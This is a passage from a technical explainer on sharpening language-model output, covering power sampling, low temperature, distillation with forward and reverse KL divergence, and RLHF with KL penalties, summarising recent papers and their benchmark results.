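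| Text | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 45.0% | 40.1% | 57.2% |
| ba | 27.5% | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| bb | 27.5% | 30.0% | 21.4% |

The first token is "a" 57% of the time under the power distribution but only 40% of the time at low temperature. Low temperature favours "b" because 55% of texts start with it, even though "ab" is more probable than either of the texts that start with "b". Lowering the temperature here makes "ab", the most probable text, less common than it was originally.

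*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods differ by one factor for each token. The factor is the sum, over all possible continuations, of the continuation's probability raised to the power. Multiplying each token's low-temperature weight by its factor gives the power distribution. In the example, "a" has one continuation with probability 1, so its factor is 1. "b" has two with probability 0.5 each, so its factor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The weights are then 0.45² × 1 = 0.2025 for "a" and 0.55² × 0.5 = 0.15125 for "b", which again makes "a" the first token 57% of the time. The factor lowers the weight of a token that looks good at first but leads to many mediocre continuations, such as a first step in a proof that commits the model to an awkward method.

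### Better answers without further training

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for real texts, because the sum in its formula covers every possible text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it by repeated revision. Their method writes a block of text, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with a probability that depends on how probable each is under the model. This comparison doesn't require the sum. The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

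They tested it on 500 competition math problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval), and difficult science questions (GPQA). Here, plausibility is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and quality is whether the answer is correct. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
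| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Reinforcement learning, which used mathematics problems with known answers, did best on MATH500, but power sampling did better on programming without further training. Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. The reinforcement-trained model's answers were also concentrated among those to which the base model assigned the highest probability. This is one reason some researchers suspect that such training mostly makes the base model's likely answers even more likely.

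A power of 4 worked best on MATH500, though accuracy was fairly stable at any power from 2 up. Karan and Du conclude that more probable reasoning tends to be better, but that aiming for the highest probability is not necessarily best.

Later work found smaller gains over low temperature in a newer model. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper's title also begins *Reasoning with Sampling*, start each revision where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. These points tend to be real decisions, such as which proof strategy to use. With Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary sampling scored 58.5% on MATH500, low temperature 77.3% and their method 80.2%. On problems from AIME 2026, a harder competition, the scores were 3.2%, 6.4% and 10.3%. Those problems are newer than the model, so it can't have memorized the answers.

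### Does the power distribution itself help?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that programs meant to approximate the power distribution don't get close to it in any practical amount of time. Instead, the programs mostly keep whichever texts have the highest probability under the model. This may be a simpler explanation for why they improve answers.

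One such program, Power-SMC, develops many partial texts in parallel, copying some and discarding others. In one run with 64 partial texts, so few had much weight that the final 64 shared only six distinct beginnings. Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with a cruder method that develops 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most probable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% on MATH500 with low-temperature sampling, 70.6% with Power-SMC and 70.0% with the cruder method.

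To test the power distribution more directly, they trained models to reproduce it. The training reward was proportional to a text's log-probability under the original model, with a penalty for KL divergence from that model. The ideal result of such training is

$$p(y \mid x)\, e^{(\alpha - 1)\log p(y \mid x)} = p(y \mid x)^\alpha,$$

before rescaling, which is exactly the power distribution.

The gains were uneven. For an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the MATH500 score from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, and the GPQA score from 35.1% to 41.0%. Both new scores were the highest of any method tested on that model. For Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, the MATH500 score rose from 41.7% to 43.6%, and the GPQA score didn't improve. Power-SMC did better on MATH500 with that model, scoring 46.6%.

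The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave answers that were far too short, much as older translation systems had produced empty texts. Talwar and colleagues explain that shorter texts have higher total probabilities, so a program that reproduces the power distribution accurately favours them. On this account, the programs that use less compute avoid the problem only because they approximate the distribution badly.

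Zhou and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They compared their method with generating many low-temperature answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability. When both used similar numbers of tokens, their method did better in five of six comparisons. But Talwar and colleagues' cruder method discards improbable texts while generating them, so it may be harder to beat than choosing among finished answers.

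In a broader comparison, Zenn and Geiping tested eight ways of choosing text, including two that approximate the power distribution. None reliably beat low-temperature sampling across their benchmarks. Adjusting a method's settings to get more probable text often made the answers less accurate.

### When sharpening makes answers worse

A result in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* by Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gives the exact condition under which more sharpening helps on a given question. Let $P$ be the probability of a correct answer at power $\alpha$. Let $\delta$ be the average log-probability of correct texts minus that of incorrect texts, where both averages are over texts sampled at that power. Then

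$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1 - P)\,\delta.$$

A small increase in the power improves accuracy if correct texts are on average more probable than incorrect ones, and reduces it if they are less probable. At very high powers, accuracy depends only on whether the single most probable text is correct. Sharpening can therefore improve accuracy at first and then reduce it.

The following invented example shows how accuracy changes when a model can write only four texts in answer to a question.

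| Texts | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct at 40%, three incorrect at 20% each | 40% | 57% | 84% |
| Three correct at 20% each, one incorrect at 40% | 60% | 43% | 16% |

When the correct texts are three different derivations of the same answer, sharpening whole texts gives most of the probability to the single incorrect text. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes a method that instead adds up the probabilities of all the texts that reach the same answer before applying the power. The correct answer then starts with 60% of the probability, and a power of 4 raises that to 84%. Majority voting at low temperature has a similar benefit when it counts final answers, because it adds together the votes from different derivations of the same answer.

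Because questions differ in this way, no single power suits all of them. Xiao and colleagues tried five powers on 20 MATH500 problems. The model did not reach its best accuracy on one problem until the power was 16, but it was always right on another at a power of 2. Average accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with a power of 4 for every problem than with the best power for each. That gap is probably somewhat too large, since the best of five noisy results tends to look better than it is.

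They then built a method that raises the power when a model's more probable texts tend to agree with its other answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for a fixed power of 4. The method also takes a vote among its samples, which may account for some of the gain. Sharpening can harm a model that training has already sharpened. For a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, low temperature reduced the MATH500 score from 49.2% to 41.2%.

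Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a similar problem when they combined sharpening with voting. They had three recent models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, each write eight answers to every problem in three benchmarks. They then compared counting the answers equally with weighting them as sharpening with a power of 4 would. For code, which has no short final answer to count, they used the similarity between programs. Weighting gave worse results in seven of the nine comparisons.

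On competition mathematics, one model scored 34.1% when votes counted equally and 15.7% when they were weighted by probability. A single answer chosen without regard to probability scored 21.5%, so here favouring probable text was worse than ignoring probability. In most of the other comparisons, the weighted vote beat a single answer. Sharpening often improved on a single sample, but not on an ordinary vote.

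In one setting, weighting raised the average probability of a correct answer from 43% to 46%, but the correct answer went from 13 percentage points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7 behind it. Yang and colleagues reduced most of the harm by weighting answers by rank and limiting the advantage of the top few. Zenn and Geiping likewise found that votes weighted by probability often did worse than votes weighted equally.

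### Training a model on its own confidence

Developers can also build sharpening into a model by rewarding it for text to which it assigns high probability, without checking whether its answers are right. Talwar and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who used a model's own log-probability as the reward. This method consistently improved accuracy over always choosing the most likely token.

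Other researchers reward the model's confidence, which differs slightly from the probability of its text. Karan and Du define confidence as the average negative entropy of the model's next-token predictions. It is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens at each step, whichever token it then writes. Zhao and colleagues (2026) used confidence as the only reward and matched the results of training on checked answers, at least in the subject they trained on.

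Such training works if the model's likely answers are mostly right. When they are wrong, the model is still rewarded just as much for becoming more certain of them, so a common misconception could become harder to remove. Zenn and Geiping suggest that a model must be accurate enough on a task before it can improve itself this way, because the link between probability and correctness was weaker where accuracy was low.

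A gain from this kind of training is also only weak evidence that a model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Talwar and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and colleagues (2026) in which models improved at mathematics even when the reward was weakly or negatively related to correct answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the training process itself, whatever the reward measures.

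### Why prose and mathematics give different results

On a mathematics problem, a model's errors may be spread over many different texts, like the weak chess players' blunders, while each correct text is likely. Sharpening then favours the correct texts. The possible versions of a story have no correct answer in common, and a version that every reader could predict is likely to be dull.

Variety also matters more in conversation than in mathematics, where repeating the correct answer to a problem does no harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that always answers "I don't know." The reply is common and often reasonable, but a chatbot that never says anything else is a poor one.

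The two lines of research also differ in how far they push toward probable text. Exact search finds the most probable text even if the model would almost never sample it, while a program that chooses among 16 samples is limited to what the model produced. Zhang and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 implies a chance of under 8% that any of 16 samples lies beyond the turning point, where quality stops rising with probability. Moderate sharpening can therefore stay below that point.

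One proposal is to use probability only to reject bad answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tests this on mathematical and common-sense questions by labelling answers above some log-probability as correct and those below it as incorrect. Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate at first, then made little difference, and finally made them less accurate. This supports using probability to filter out very unlikely answers. The final drop in accuracy isn't evidence of a likelihood trap, because a high enough threshold will reject many correct answers even if the most probable answers are the best.

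Length also accounts for some of the difference. Talwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write several low-temperature answers to each MATH500 problem. Choosing the answer with the highest total log-probability gave 62.6% accuracy, no better than a single low-temperature answer. Accuracy was 67.2% when they instead chose by average log-probability per token, which corrects for length.

But length and repetition can't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-2 write passages of exactly 30 tokens and discarded any beyond the turning point. They then sampled from a sharpened distribution over the remaining passages, which is essentially the power distribution without the trap. At equal diversity, readers still rated the results below those of methods that adjust one token at a time. Sharpening whole texts seems to have done little for GPT-2's prose, even without its worst failures.

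Favouring probable text has worked better with more recent models on everyday requests. Karan and Du used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own on 805 prompts, such as requests for film reviews or help with emails. With Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling raised the score from 7.1 to 8.6, while low temperature lowered it to 5.3. With Phi-3.5-mini, both methods raised the score, low temperature by slightly more. Many of these requests fall between a story and a mathematics problem, since they allow many good answers but an answer can still clearly fail. Human readers might not share GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, though.

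## What does a student model keep when it is trained to match a teacher?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small model that can do much of what a large one can but costs less to run. In this section, plausibility means how probable an answer is under the teacher, not under a base model. A smaller student usually can't copy its teacher perfectly, and what it loses depends partly on how developers measure the mismatch between the two.

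### Two directions of KL divergence

Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution over answers and $q$ the student's. Forward KL averages over the teacher's answers, and reverse KL averages over the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Forward KL is large when the student almost never gives an answer that the teacher often gives, so the student has to cover all of the teacher's common answers. Reverse KL is large when the student often gives an answer that the teacher almost never gives, and omitting one of the teacher's answers raises it much less. A student with limited capacity can therefore do well on reverse KL by concentrating on a single peak of the teacher's distribution. Researchers call this "mode-seeking" because they call each peak a "mode".

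Suppose a teacher gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time, an excellent one 39% of the time and nonsense 1% of the time. Suppose also that the student is so limited that it can only have one of three distributions. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Student | Mediocre | Excellent | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Mostly mediocre | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
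| Mostly excellent | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.82 |

Forward KL selects the spread-out student, which produces nonsense 30 times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL selects the mostly mediocre student, which produces no more nonsense than the teacher but gives an excellent answer only 2% of the time. If an excellent answer scores one point and a mediocre one half a point, the teacher averages 0.69 and both of these students average about 0.5. The mostly excellent student would average 0.98, but it ranks last under both directions of KL because neither formula measures quality.

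If the teacher's first two probabilities were the other way round, reverse KL would select the mostly excellent student. Mode-seeking removes nonsense but selects the commonest answer, which need not be the best. A low temperature has the same weakness, and reverse KL is closely related to temperature. It can be split into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_y q(y) \log p(y) - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the student's entropy. The first term is lowest when the student always gives the teacher's most likely answer, and the second rewards the student for staying varied. With equal weights, an unlimited student copies the teacher exactly. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, show that changing the balance between the terms makes the ideal student a copy of the teacher at a different temperature. If the first term counts double, the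 ideal student is the teacher at a temperature of 0.5. In the example, it would give the mediocre answer 70% of the time and the excellent one 30%.

### MiniLLM and generalized distillation

Until about 2023, researchers distilled language models mainly with forward KL, or by training the student on text the teacher had written. Gu, Dong and colleagues argued for reverse KL instead in *MiniLLM* (2023). They wanted the student to ignore the teacher's rarer variants, because an open-ended prompt has more possible answers than a small model can represent. In their method, the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities determine which parts to reinforce. This is on-policy training, in which the student learns from its own text rather than from text written by the teacher or by people, as in off-policy training.

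The teachers were three large models fine-tuned on about 12,500 human-written instructions and responses, and the students were smaller models from the same families. GPT-4 scored each answer against a reference answer. On one test set, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.4 when trained with reverse KL, 73.7 with forward KL and 73.6 when trained on the teacher's text. Its 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.0. Volunteers also preferred the reverse-KL student to the other students.

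The reverse-KL student wrote better answers, by GPT-4's scores, than a model fine-tuned directly on human-written answers, but it was slightly worse at predicting those human-written answers, with a loss of 3.95 compared with 3.89. Gu and colleagues found little reduction in variety, but they measured variety by how often four-word sequences recurred. A student could do well on that measure and still give much the same answer to a prompt every time.

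They also found that, without certain safeguards, a small GPT-2 student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. Reverse KL kept falling even as the text got worse. Removing the correction for length lowered the student's score for overlap with the reference answers from 24.6 to 14.7. The student's strings appear to be the same kind of bad but probable text found by searches for a model's mode.

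MiniLLM changed the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training text at once. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) varied them separately, using a method called generalized knowledge distillation. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. On summarization, translation and school mathematics, students generally did better when they were trained on text they had generated themselves.

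The best direction of KL divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL was much better for following general instructions, but forward KL did well on mathematics. For news summaries sampled at a temperature of 1, mode-seeking measures such as reverse KL gave higher quality and less variety. The differences in quality shrank at lower temperatures and nearly disappeared when the student always chose its most likely token. Lowering the temperature could therefore provide much of the benefit of reverse KL for summaries.

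### Does reverse KL really seek modes?

Papers as recent as *Muted Distillation* (2026) repeat the simple account that reverse KL doesn't penalize a student for dropping some of the teacher's modes. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A language model is less restricted than a single bell curve because it can give several tokens a high probability at once.

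Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, reject the simple account for language models. They report that the two directions of KL divergence share the same objective and lead to the same result after enough training. But they acknowledge that developers seldom train for that long, so the direction can still matter in practice.

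Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, explain when the direction of KL divergence matters. Both directions change a student in nearly the same way if it is already close to its teacher, but they change it differently if it is far away or can't represent the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student fully trained with forward KL has higher entropy than its teacher, by exactly the amount of KL divergence that remains.

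The proof also covers pretraining, which uses forward KL with people as the teacher. It implies that a base model's average entropy on its training text equals its loss, and this was nearly true of the OLMo 2 models. An imperfect base model therefore tends to spread some probability over text that people wouldn't write, rather than concentrating too much of it on text they would write.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In a small simulated model, it lowered the student's entropy until the teacher became too hard to copy, and then raised it. Zucchet and Linderman didn't see that reversal on average in real language models. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems with three teachers. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it every time, whether the text came from the student or the teacher. The source of the text had only a third to a half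 as much effect as the choice of KL. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results agree, so the simple account seems roughly right for ordinary distillation.

But lower entropy doesn't show that the student kept the right things. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that reverse KL can be low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on less likely tokens.

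Reverse KL can also make a student worse at predicting text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters had a loss of 2.42 after training with forward KL and 2.70 after training with reverse KL. The reverse-KL student therefore gave the tokens that actually came next about 24% less probability, on a geometric average. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a developer who wants good answers, so which direction is better depends on whether one measures plausibility or quality.

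### Students that copied ChatGPT's style

Outsiders can't compute either direction of KL exactly if a company sells access to a model's text but keeps its probabilities private. They can still train on the text, which approximates minimizing forward KL. By early 2023, several groups had done this with ChatGPT and reported that their small models nearly matched it.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

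Tests of ability gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects Wikipedia covers.

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad mix made both students worse than the models they started from, and it didn't improve their scores on tests of programming or general knowledge either. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines partly to a mismatch between the conversational training text and the format of the tests. The students may therefore have forgotten less than the scores suggest, but they didn't gain the abilities that the crowdworkers' ratings implied.

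The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the same model before it was trained to match ChatGPT and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, a student wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the differences it listed were wrong.

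One likely reason is that style affects almost every token of an answer, while a fact may depend on only a few, so a student can fit most of the text well without learning the facts. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. On this view, training a student to state facts it didn't learn in pretraining may teach it to guess. Larger base models improved the results, which fits this explanation.

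The student models' answers could pass for ChatGPT's, and crowdworkers without expertise mistook that resemblance for quality. GPT-4 tended to make the same mistake as a judge, although it favoured ChatGPT slightly more than people did. The researchers had excluded programming prompts from the human ratings because crowdworkers couldn't reliably check the answers.

### Distilling reasoning

Later students gained ability that style can't explain. It showed in their scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition marked on final answers, where a confident tone doesn't help. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems in steps, served as the teacher for several smaller models. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 brought Qwen2.5-7B to 55.5% on the 2024 AIME and Qwen2.5-14B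 to 69.7%. A newer student with 8 billion parameters reached 86%.

This shows that a student can learn more than style from a teacher's text, which Gudibande and colleagues hadn't entirely denied. Their students did learn from narrow training on questions like those in the test, and mathematics is narrow compared with everything people ask ChatGPT. The later students also started from better base models, and their examples contained worked reasoning as well as answers. These changes came together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

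Their warning about facts has held up better. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that could answer questions about the company's internal documents, and had to train it on those documents. This raised its score on such questions from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the model's earlier version then brought instruction-following back up to 83%. The earlier version could not have supplied the facts in the documents, because it had never been trained on them.

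### Teachers that mark the student's own work

A student that learns only from its teacher's solutions rarely sees what to do after a mistake the teacher wouldn't make. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solution and the teacher score every token. In the common version, the reward for a token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

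where $y_{<t}$ is the text the student has written so far. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward is positive when the teacher thinks the token more likely than the student does, and negative when it thinks it less likely. On average, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL at that step.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model attempted a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the puzzle, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the earlier reasoning. The teacher's scores can locate the step where a solution went wrong, even though they measure how plausible each token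 is in context and not whether the result is correct.

On-policy distillation takes little compute. According to Thinking Machines, the Qwen3 developers at the Chinese company Alibaba started with a student that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in about 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 problems with another model's solutions, which brought it to 60%. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 more problems brought it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with ready-made solutions alone would have taken about 2 million problems in total.

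In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model on mathematics using reinforcement learning with checked answers, then used the result to teach the original base model by distillation. The student matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company interprets this to mean that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, which distillation can then copy directly.

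On-policy distillation has since become common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers used it and reported substantial gains. The method can also transfer habits that have little to do with correctness. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance, though no reward depended on length or correct answers.

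A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Li, Zuo and colleagues gave a small base model two teachers with broadly similar test scores, and the model learned more from the one whose likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start of training. Across their experiments, the overlap rose from 72% to 91% when training succeeded and stayed almost flat when it failed. Larger teachers from the same training process as the student improved it little, while teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning improved it much more.

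Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to what the student writes. But a teacher can also assign high probability to bad text, such as the meaningless strings in the MiniLLM experiments. Thinking Machines' version rewards each token only for its own score, not for making later tokens easier to predict, which probably reduces the incentive for the student to drift into repetition. Even so, Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable towards the end of long answers.

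### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Some of Gu and colleagues' students scored higher than their teachers. On one test set, a 760-million-parameter GPT-2 student scored 37.7 for overlap with the reference answers, while its teacher, which was twice as large, scored 31.8. The researchers suggest that the teacher was less used to continuing from its own mistakes because it had learned only from ready-made text.

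Another possible explanation is that the student won partly because its output was less random. Both models wrote at a temperature of 1, and reverse KL tends to make a student less random than its teacher. The teacher might therefore have caught up at a lower temperature. The result also depends on the measure. The 7-billion-parameter student beat its teacher for overlap on the same test set, but GPT-4 rated it below its teacher on all three sets it judged.

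A student can also leave out its teacher's random errors, much as a chess model at low temperature leaves out individual players' blunders. *What Makes a Strong Model* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in linear regression, a far simpler setting than a language model. A student trained gradually learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weakest hardly at all, so it can recover the main pattern from a teacher's noisy labels and filter out some of the noise. But an error that the teacher makes consistently is part of the pattern, so the student will probably learn it. This problem is most serious when the student is more capable than its teacher.

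*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that sends each question to a teacher specialized in its subject. A student that learned well from all these teachers could also outperform each of them on a broad test, just as a model can by imitating a lawyer on law and a cryptographer on codes. Within each subject, it would still be trained only to match the specialist.

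Without such an advantage, matching a teacher can erase a student's lead. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics and distilled it from its own earlier version, and it fell back almost exactly to its old level. They repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to about the same level again. The two teachers came from the same training process and apparently favoured nearly the same tokens in the student's text. The larger teacher's higher score did not help because the student was rewarded for matching the teacher's choices, whether or not its answers were correct.

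Information from outside the teacher can prevent this. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but receives extra feedback about how to solve the problem, so the student learns to solve problems on its own that it could already solve with feedback. Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL works badly here, because the teacher is updated from the student and each loss of variety carries over to the next round. Developers can also combine distillation with a separate reward. When Agarwal and colleagues rewarded summaries that the source article supported, the student's summaries were more factually consistent than those of its teacher, a model 12 times as large.

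## When answers are trained and judged by preference, does plausible text win?

Instead of training a model to match a teacher, developers can train it on people's choices between answers. One reason to do so, given in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Whether preference training fixes this depends on how closely it keeps the model to its original probabilities, and on whether the people judging prefer the better answer or the more familiar one.

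### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually begin by fine-tuning a base model on example answers. They then ask people to choose between pairs of the model's answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$. The usual assumption is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

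$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}},$$

so an answer whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of comparisons. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

If reward were the only goal, the ideal model would always give the single answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. To prevent it, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $p$ is the model before preference training and $q$ is the model in training, the goal for each prompt is to maximize

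$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, $p$ is usually the model fine-tuned on example answers, so its probabilities already differ somewhat from a base model's. The mathematics is the same for both, and the examples here treat $p$ as a base model.

To find the best possible $q$, write out the KL divergence and divide everything by $-\beta$. The goal is now to minimize

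$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Next, define a new distribution

$$p_+(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize then equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_+) - \log Z$. $Z$ does not depend on $q$, and KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best $q$ is $p_+$. After ideal training, an answer's probability is its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to make the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

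### How much reward an implausible answer needs

Suppose a plausible answer has a base probability of 0.10 and a reward of 0, and a better answer has a base probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1. The plausible answer starts out 100 times as likely, so the better one overtakes it only if $e^{1/\beta}$ is more than 100. That means $\beta$ must be below $1/\log 100$, or about 0.217.

| β | Plausible answer | Better answer |
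|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.217 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 95.7% |

Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarization, so realistic settings fall on both sides of the threshold. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. When the better answer is less likely, the penalty has to be weaker for it to win. If the plausible answer were a million times as likely as the better one, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.072.

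The misconception that half of people believe is a much easier case, because the model starts out equally likely to give the correct answer. If the correct answer's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal model would repeat the misconception about once in 22,000 answers. But if raters share the misconception and prefer answers that repeat it, the same training would make the correct answer just as rare.

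The formula describes ideal training. In ordinary RLHF, the model must produce an answer before the reward model can score it, so training may never discover an excellent answer with a base probability of one in a billion. The reward is also only an estimate of quality. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which pairs of raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, one set of experiments found that an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's scores at the same KL divergence but did not improve the true reward.

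### Does higher reward mean lower probability?

Tan and colleagues use the formula to argue that plausibility and quality trade off in models trained on preferences. Here, plausibility is an answer's log-probability under the model before preference training, and quality is the reward model's score. The argument starts by taking the logarithm of the ideal distribution:

$$\log p_+(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

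Now sample $N$ answers from the trained model and average each term. In a large sample, the average of $\log p_+(y)$ will be close to $-H(p_+)$, where $H(p_+)$ is the trained model's entropy. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y_i) \approx \log Z - H(p_+).$$

The right-hand side is constant for a given model, so a large sample with a higher average reward should have a lower average log-probability. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, an average reward 0.1 higher goes with an average log-probability about 1 lower. Tan and colleagues prove that the chance of a sample deviating from this relationship by more than a fixed margin shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$, and exponentially fast for transformers.

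They tested the prediction on an invented model with 1,000 possible texts and on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF to be helpful. For the Llama model, they generated 2,000 answers with each combination of five sampling methods and five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. They then resampled each set of answers many times and compared the averages. Average reward tended to fall as average log-probability rose, with correlations of −0.92 for the invented model and −0.93 for Llama. Among individual texts, however, the more probable ones tended to have higher rewards, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.38.

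The equation is a weaker result than it appears. In a large enough sample, average log-probability and average reward each settle at a fixed value, so ordinary samples from one model barely differ in either, which leaves little room for a tradeoff. Across independent samples of equal size, the small differences that remain in the two averages have the same correlation as log-probability and reward do across individual texts. If more plausible answers tend to have higher rewards, samples that happen to be more plausible will also tend to have higher average rewards.

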